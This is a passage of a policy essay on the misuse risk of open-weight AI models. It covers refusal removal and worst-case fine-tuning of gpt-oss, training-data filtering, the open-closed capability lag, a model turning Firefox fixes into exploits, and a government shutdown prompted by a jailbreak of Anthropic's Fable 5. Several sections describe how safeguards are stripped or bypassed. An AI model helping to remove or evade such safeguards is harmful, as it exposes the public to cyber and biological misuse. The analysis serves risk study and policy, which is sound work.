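Security researchers can also use these models to study attacks, and police can use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the tools for removing restrictions, told NPR that a very small set of companies currently decides what AI may talk about, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He is also working to keep the tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down altered models. People who share his view and people who fear terrorism agree that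 restrictions are easy to remove, though they disagree about whether removing them is good.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the risk of a release by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all working at OpenAI, object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the published version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it.

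OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. They then tested how well it knew practical details that experts rarely write down, found mistakes in protocols, and answered long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

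In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They tested it on harder puzzles written for professionals and on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

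| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests by SecureBio | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

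No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of the professional puzzles to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live network would risk being noticed.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group also found that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

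OpenAI had an interest in the answer, since it designed the test, ran it and then decided about its own product. But it did more than its competitors reported doing. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, and only the one for gpt-oss described a test of this kind. (The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.)

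OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous beside them than it was. But a real attacker might do better than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools around the model, and did not try teaching it the dangerous material filtered out of its original training data.

The most worrying result was on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, which used protocols written out by PhD biologists that weren't available online. On this test, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models, both with and without the extra training. Knowing why an experiment failed is probably one of the things a beginner needs most, so this exception deserves more weight than it gets in an average across all the tests.

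### Why the result depends on its date

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to measure its marginal risk, so the result depends on which models were already available. An identical gpt-oss would have added more risk if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had not already published their models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too.

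The best open and closed models were already quite capable in absolute terms in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that both came within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts on OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge.

Open-weight models have since improved quickly at hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, starting with access to a deliberately vulnerable corporate network, K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss on different ranges a year earlier, so the scores aren't directly comparable,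 but gpt-oss didn't finish any of them unaided. A developer that published a model as good as K3 in August 2026 could truthfully have said that it added little to what hackers could already download.

A test can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Others may later develop better fine-tuning methods, or better software for turning a model into an agent, and apply them to a model published years earlier.

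### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text with and without material about dual-use biology. A simple program flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones during the last part of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

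The filtered models did badly on questions about dual-use biology but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards that developers add after pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model.

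But filtered models could still use the relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it along with the question, so an attacker might get round the filter by connecting a model to a search engine or giving it a textbook. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be worse at researching it, just as human novices search a subject less well than experts do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

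Filtering may also work less well at full scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and larger models may learn from whatever traces a filter misses. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it, which may explain why the results differed from those of the experiment. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

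They also doubt that even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would delay an attacker for long, because that may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right training text could be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows how much harder. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

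Developers can also try to train a model to resist changes from later fine-tuning, but so far this has worked poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues also read documentation from ten developers, none of whom mentioned using such methods.

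Scrambling a model's internal processing of dangerous topics partly makes up for the weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that it helped stop their models from using dangerous information supplied with a question. But they defeated every defence they tried, including filtering and scrambling together, by fine-tuning a model before supplying the information.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance can therefore only make removing them more expensive. That could still be valuable, since far fewer people could afford to spend $2 million than $200. Tamper resistance can add at most the cost of building an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker who could afford that wouldn't need the published one.

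### Releasing only weaker models

A developer can instead publish weaker models and keep its strongest on its own servers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025 when it published gpt-oss. This is more dependable than the other remedies because fine-tuning seldom turns a weak model into a strong one. OpenAI's specialists could barely improve gpt-oss at hacking.

However, "weaker" is a relative term. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. One developer's restraint also achieves little if others publish stronger models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says that in tests UK AISI reported in July 2026, the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier.

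Researchers have considered a compromise in which users download most of a model and the developer keeps the rest on its server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. The user's computer and the server also have to exchange data for every token the model generates, which slows it down. Even if these problems were solved, users couldn't run the whole model themselves, so this would be a step towards publishing weights rather than a way to publish them safely.

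### Why biology is easier to protect than software

Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity because most people who use a general model never need to know how to make a virus more transmissible. A developer can remove much of that knowledge and still have a product that writes, translates and programs as well as before. But hacking draws on skills in programming, computer networking and finding bugs, which are among the main things customers pay for. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether any filter can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones.

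In OpenAI's test, gpt-oss usually failed at hacking for reasons that had little to do with hacking skill. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. A later model that is better at long tasks in general will probably also be better at hacking, even if its developer removes every hacking tutorial from the training data.

Trained refusals, which tamper resistance is meant to preserve, also provided less protection in cybersecurity to begin with. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cyber tests, so removing its refusals gave an attacker nothing extra. In biology, removing them accounted for part of the gain. For cybersecurity, withholding strong models is the only one of these remedies with good evidence behind it, but it also depends most on what other developers do.

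### What it costs to run Kimi K3

The main obstacle left to someone who has downloaded a very large model is running it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights and says Moonshot released them in a format called MXFP4, which uses about 4 bits for each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the minimum size is:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

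To run at a useful speed, the model normally has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding 1.4 terabytes would take at least ten.

In practice, running K3 takes more accelerators. The published files come to about 1.56 terabytes, probably because MXFP4 also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits. That raises the minimum to twelve H200s, before counting the memory the model needs while running. H200s usually come in machines of eight, and one user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page running K3 on two such machines, or sixteen accelerators. The *Kimi K3* guide for vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists a minimum of eight GB300s, a newer type with more memory. Moonshot recommended 64 or more accelerators, according to Northflank (2026), a cloud company.

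This equipment can be rented instead of bought. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median rental price of an H200 in November 2026 at $4.61 an hour. The table uses that price.

| What somebody wants to run | Memory for the weights | H200s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 at exactly 4 bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 10 | $46 |
| K3's published files, weights only | 1.56 TB | 12 | $55 |
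| K3 as the user actually ran it | 1.56 TB | 16 | $74 |
| K3 compressed to 2.5 bits per weight | about 0.9 TB | 8 | $37 |
| A model with 120 billion weights, at 4 bits | 0.06 TB | 1 | $5 |

*Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed version that its publisher offers to people without large hardware budgets. By this arithmetic, its weights should fit in a single machine with eight H200s, though compression this severe may make the model less capable.

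Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour each, or about $33 to $220 for sixteen. The cheapest listings may not offer two linked machines. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* page listed a machine with eight H200s at $47.76 an hour in most regions, or about $96 for two machines.

Running K3 privately is poor value for ordinary work. In the user's test, the sixteen accelerators produced about 147 tokens a second when handling 54 requests at once. At $74 an hour, that is about $140 per million tokens, whereas Moonshot charged $15 per million for output from its hosted model, according to Northflank. Throughput was still rising as requests increased, so a better setup would narrow the gap. Most honest users who don't need privacy will still choose the hosted service, where Moonshot can see their requests, but someone with a reason to hide may be willing to pay nine times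 as much.

These costs stop a teenager with a laptop, and probably most lone extremists, from running K3 themselves, but $74 an hour is trivial for a government or a successful ransomware gang. Even a small criminal group could rent the accelerators for eight hours for about $590. Renting leaves payment records, and a cloud company can close a suspicious account, but it may not know what the customer is asking the model.

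Users can avoid the cloud company by buying their own hardware. Users on Moonshot AI's page estimated that 22 new H100s, an older accelerator, would cost $550,000 to $660,000. One suggested that a cluster of sixteen desktop machines could run K3 for about $100,000, though nobody in the discussion had tried it yet.

Only one person has to pay these costs, because that person could strip K3 of its safeguards, host it in a country that tolerates the business, and sell access to people who couldn't run it themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center article raises this possibility and calls the model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

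Many attackers also don't need a model as large as K3. A smaller one can write a convincing phishing email, and a model the size of gpt-oss-120b can run on a single accelerator rented for about $5 an hour. Models that run on a cheap laptop are weaker still, but they improve with each generation. People can download versions with the safeguards already removed.

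## How long a closed model stays ahead

If Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve someone, that person can download an open-weight model the same day, but even the best one may be too weak for the job. They would then have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Estimates of this open-closed lag published since October 2025 range from three to ten months. The wait equals the whole lag on the day a closed model comes out, but four months later it may be only a few weeks.

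### How researchers measure the lag

The research group Epoch AI compares open and closed models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single number. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months for the year so far.

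In its May calculation, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent date on which the world's strongest model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This method favours open-weight models, because one that probably trails slightly still counts as having caught up if the scores are too uncertain to rule out a tie. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

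The size of the gap supports the longer figure. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). A user who was refused and needed a fully equivalent model would therefore probably have waited six or seven months, not four.

These figures describe general ability, but an attacker needs particular skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated networks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost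 seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. In the United States, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch put the lag at six to seven months but warned that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

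Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, so it lagged by about five months. In a comparison not specific to hacking, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

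The table adds a comparison of 17 benchmarks that separates public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

| Who measured it | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
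| The same comparison | 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores | 93 days |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can train a model on questions similar to those in a public test, or on the test questions themselves, and the score then overstates what the model can do. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) also suspects that public scores understate the gap between open and closed models, even though he builds open models and campaigns for them. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because testers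 often run Chinese models on third-party servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported no lag on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, but trailed both on a test of building exploits. An attacker who only needs to find flaws may therefore have a much shorter wait than one who also needs the model to exploit them.

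Epoch's index also leaves out models with too few public test results. Companies don't always release their best models, and counting the unreleased ones would lengthen the lag. For misuse, it makes sense to leave out a model that nobody outside the company can use, since a user who is refused access is no worse off than anyone else outside the company. But if the company gives selected defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the model should count from that day, because that is when their head start begins.

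These estimates all measure how long earlier leads lasted, and the current lead may last longer. In July AISI warned that its result did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which gains if people regard open-weight models as dangerous. GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index in October, so whether the lead had ended depends on how close a model must come to count as equivalent.

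The same disagreement affects policy. In a November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, citing the comparison with Mythos Preview. Epoch's figure of six to seven months suggests that the assumed lag was still roughly right. But a model six months behind the frontier may still be able to do serious damage.

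Some attackers don't need to wait for a better model, because a weaker one is already good enough. The chairmen's report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Open-weight models are also cheap enough for attackers to try repeatedly. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

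### GLM-5.3 and Firefox

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before it ships them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes there as ordinary improvements. But a skilled reader can work out which flaw a change repairs and attack users who haven't received the fix. Security specialists call the time between publication and delivery the patch gap.

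*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, some simple tools and only the information public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. The goal was to make a web page that would take a file from any visitor's computer.

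GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment. They also spent around $100,000 trying unsuccessfully to attack Google Chrome in the same way. GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent Firefox versions. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make further attacks harder. The experiment didn't test whether the attacker could lure anyone to the page or escape notice afterwards.

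Even so, this is strong evidence that an attacker who is refused access to a closed model can find a substitute for this kind of work. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, but that was a different test, so the success rates aren't comparable. Only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos Preview, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

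### Distillation

The leading American companies have far more money and computing power than the developers of open-weight models, and Lambert is surprised that open-weight models haven't fallen further behind. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce answers that good.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The House chairmen's report goes further and attributes "much of" China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. It cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent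 accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers.

Anthropic would rather attribute a competitor's success to copying than to good research, and the chairmen were arguing against American reliance on Chinese models. The copying may well have happened on the scale they describe, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much it helped. Assuming an average answer of 1,000 words, 16 million answers come to 16 billion words, while pretraining a large model takes trillions. A model may still learn far more from a good answer to a hard question than from an average web page, so the small share doesn't show that the copying helped little.

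The amount each company copied also corresponds poorly to how well its models performed at hacking. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax made more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet AISI chose DeepSeek's V4-Pro as a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai, whose GLM models did better still, was not among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February.

Lambert thinks distillation probably explains much of how open-weight models keep up, but is becoming less important. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. They can set this up without answers from a rival's model. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Lambert adds that Chinese laboratories deliberately share ideas and build on each other's work, which would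 help them catch up even if none copied an American model.

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within five months, even though Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public. This suggests that copying isn't the main reason open-weight models catch up, and that stopping distillation would lengthen the lag without making it permanent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold through its API from April. A provider also can't stop distillation completely while it sells its model's answers to the public, because some customers can collect them.

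### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for open models to catch up. They get the model without its external filters and can remove its trained refusals, as with any open-weight model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
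|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the theft is a top priority for their government |

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed for roughly SL3, which meant stopping most criminal groups but not promising to withstand sophisticated state attackers. Outsiders can't easily check which level a company has reached, partly because a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. The group that got into Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 used the model without taking its weights, but the breach shows that a supplier can weaken a company's security.

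Who steals the weights affects how much the theft shortens the wait for everyone else. An intelligence service would probably keep the model for its own use, so an ordinary criminal would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. If the thief put the weights online, as somebody did with Meta's restricted LLaMA model in March 2023, the wait would end for everyone with enough hardware to run the model. Even the longest estimate in the table assumes that nobody leaks the weights.

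### The adaptation buffer

In 2025, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, suggested treating a temporary lead as time for society to prepare. When a frontier model first acquires a dangerous capability, only a few developers can offer it. Reaching the same level then becomes cheaper, until many people can do it. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. She presents using it as an alternative to trying to stop the capability from spreading, which would require intrusive control and would probably fail.

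AISI likewise describes the lag in hacking as "preparation time" for defenders, and defenders did use the time that Anthropic gave them by restricting Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix, and Mozilla is unusually well placed to fix flaws and get the fixes installed. By late October, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described a steep rise in the number of known flaws and cited a report that emergency responders were under strain.

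### A timeline for software

Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly flaws can be found and fixes delivered to users' computers. Some of these steps have been fast. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time from a published Firefox fix to the release that contained it was 19 days, while fixes for the software that large organisations use can take many weeks or months.

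The table uses the two weeks and the 19 days for a browser. All its other figures are invented. Times are counted from when defenders get the closed model, and the lag is the time from then until attackers have an open-weight equivalent.

| Days needed to | Browser | Office software | Factory equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaws | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Write and test the fixes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
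| Release the fixes | 19 | 30 | 60 |
| Get most users to install them | 14 | 90 | 365 |
| **Total** | **77** | **180** | **515** |
| With a lag of 4 months (122 days) | 45 days to spare | 58 days late | 393 days late |
| With a lag of 7 months (213 days) | 136 days to spare | 33 days to spare | 302 days late |

The browser is patched in time whether the lag is four months or seven, while the factory equipment is patched too late in both cases. Only the office software needs the extra three months to be patched in time. Owners of factory equipment would gain more from installing fixes sooner than from any plausible increase in the lag.

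The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that attackers learn nothing until they have an equivalent model. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's own fixes to work out where to look. An attacker with such a model can start as soon as a fix becomes public, even if the model could never have found the flaw without it. In the example, that leaves browser users exposed for up to 33 days and office users for up to 120, however far ahead the best closed model is.

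Keeping the source code private gives only partial protection, since attackers can reverse-engineer the finished update. Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 Windows fixes without source code. Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this too. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an attack.

Each stronger closed model can find flaws that the previous one missed, and open-weight models catch up a few months later. A software company that needs 180 days for a full round of repairs will still be installing one set of fixes when the next arrives. It may do better to fix whole classes of flaw, for example by rewriting old code in a safer programming language, though that usually takes longer than a single fix.

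### Why a few months buy less in biology

Biological defences are slower than software updates. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines from large trials about 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and most people in the world still had to wait for a dose. A closed model's lead of four or seven months would have ended before anyone outside a trial was vaccinated.

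Mozilla could use the head start to find and repair flaws in its own code before an attack. A vaccine maker can't do the same, because nobody can vaccinate people against a virus that an attacker has yet to design. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and early detection of outbreaks, take years to build. But companies that make DNA to order could start checking their customers more carefully within months, if they were willing or a government required it.

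The lag in biology may also differ from the lag in hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about one from the other. OpenAI's tests suggest the lag in biology can be short. The specially trained version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on outside biology tests, and OpenAI published gpt-oss less than four months after it released o3. Removing dangerous material from the training data could lengthen the lag in biology, but only if all the developers of the best open-weight models do it. A restriction on biological capabilities would have to last for years to give the slower defences time to work, and the developers of closed models cannot make it last that long by themselves.

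## When a government decides who may use a hosted model

Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict only their own models. For control to last, developers of possible substitutes must restrict theirs too, which is the fourth premise. A government can force developers in its own country to do so. The clearest example so far is the US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

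### From launch to shutdown

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models that are especially good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

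Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
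| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the shutdown took only hours and that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

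Restoring access took much longer. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the shutdown at 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first.

The order was also imprecise. Commerce meant to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had to exclude Americans as well. Checking passports wouldn't have fully solved this, because the export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals. Two Brazilian engineers could have had different rights to use Fable 5 if only one had a green card.

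Nationality is a poor guide to misuse. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American ransomware gang could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. Instead, the shutdown stopped all misuse and all legitimate use of both models. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, its Targetedness Ratio was 1, so it was worthwhile only if the models were doing more harm than good.

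The reason the order covered Mythos 5 is less clear. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners doing defensive work. Commerce may have been concerned about foreigners among those partners, but American defenders also lost the model for two weeks.

Rasser argues that the government needs options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. One option was to have Fable 5 refuse all cybersecurity questions for a few weeks, as it already refused almost all biology questions. Everyone who used it for other work could have carried on. Officials might have hesitated to rely on a filter that somebody had just bypassed, but a much broader filter is harder to bypass.

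### Two accounts of what Amazon found

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws despite its safeguards. For one flaw, it also wrote code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

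The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein relates the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". By this account, the administration issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

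Anthropic said on 12 June that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic did not mention an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5, but Bove cites a Politico report of such requests, which supports part of Sacks's account.

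Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the Amazon report. Eight models could reproduce the attack demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

If these results are right, the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, at least on the software Amazon used. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a withdrawn product to defend. The results also don't show what the same technique would have achieved on harder software, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Kimi K2.7 misses. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability and only breached the safety margin around its filters.

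Both sides accept that the bypass worked, and they disagree mostly about what standard to apply. The government apparently thought it was enough that somebody had got past the safeguards of a very capable model within days of its launch. This is partly reasonable, because a worse jailbreak might have followed, and acting only after a successful attack would be too late. Anthropic wanted evidence that the bypass added to what attackers could already do. It warned that applying the government's standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

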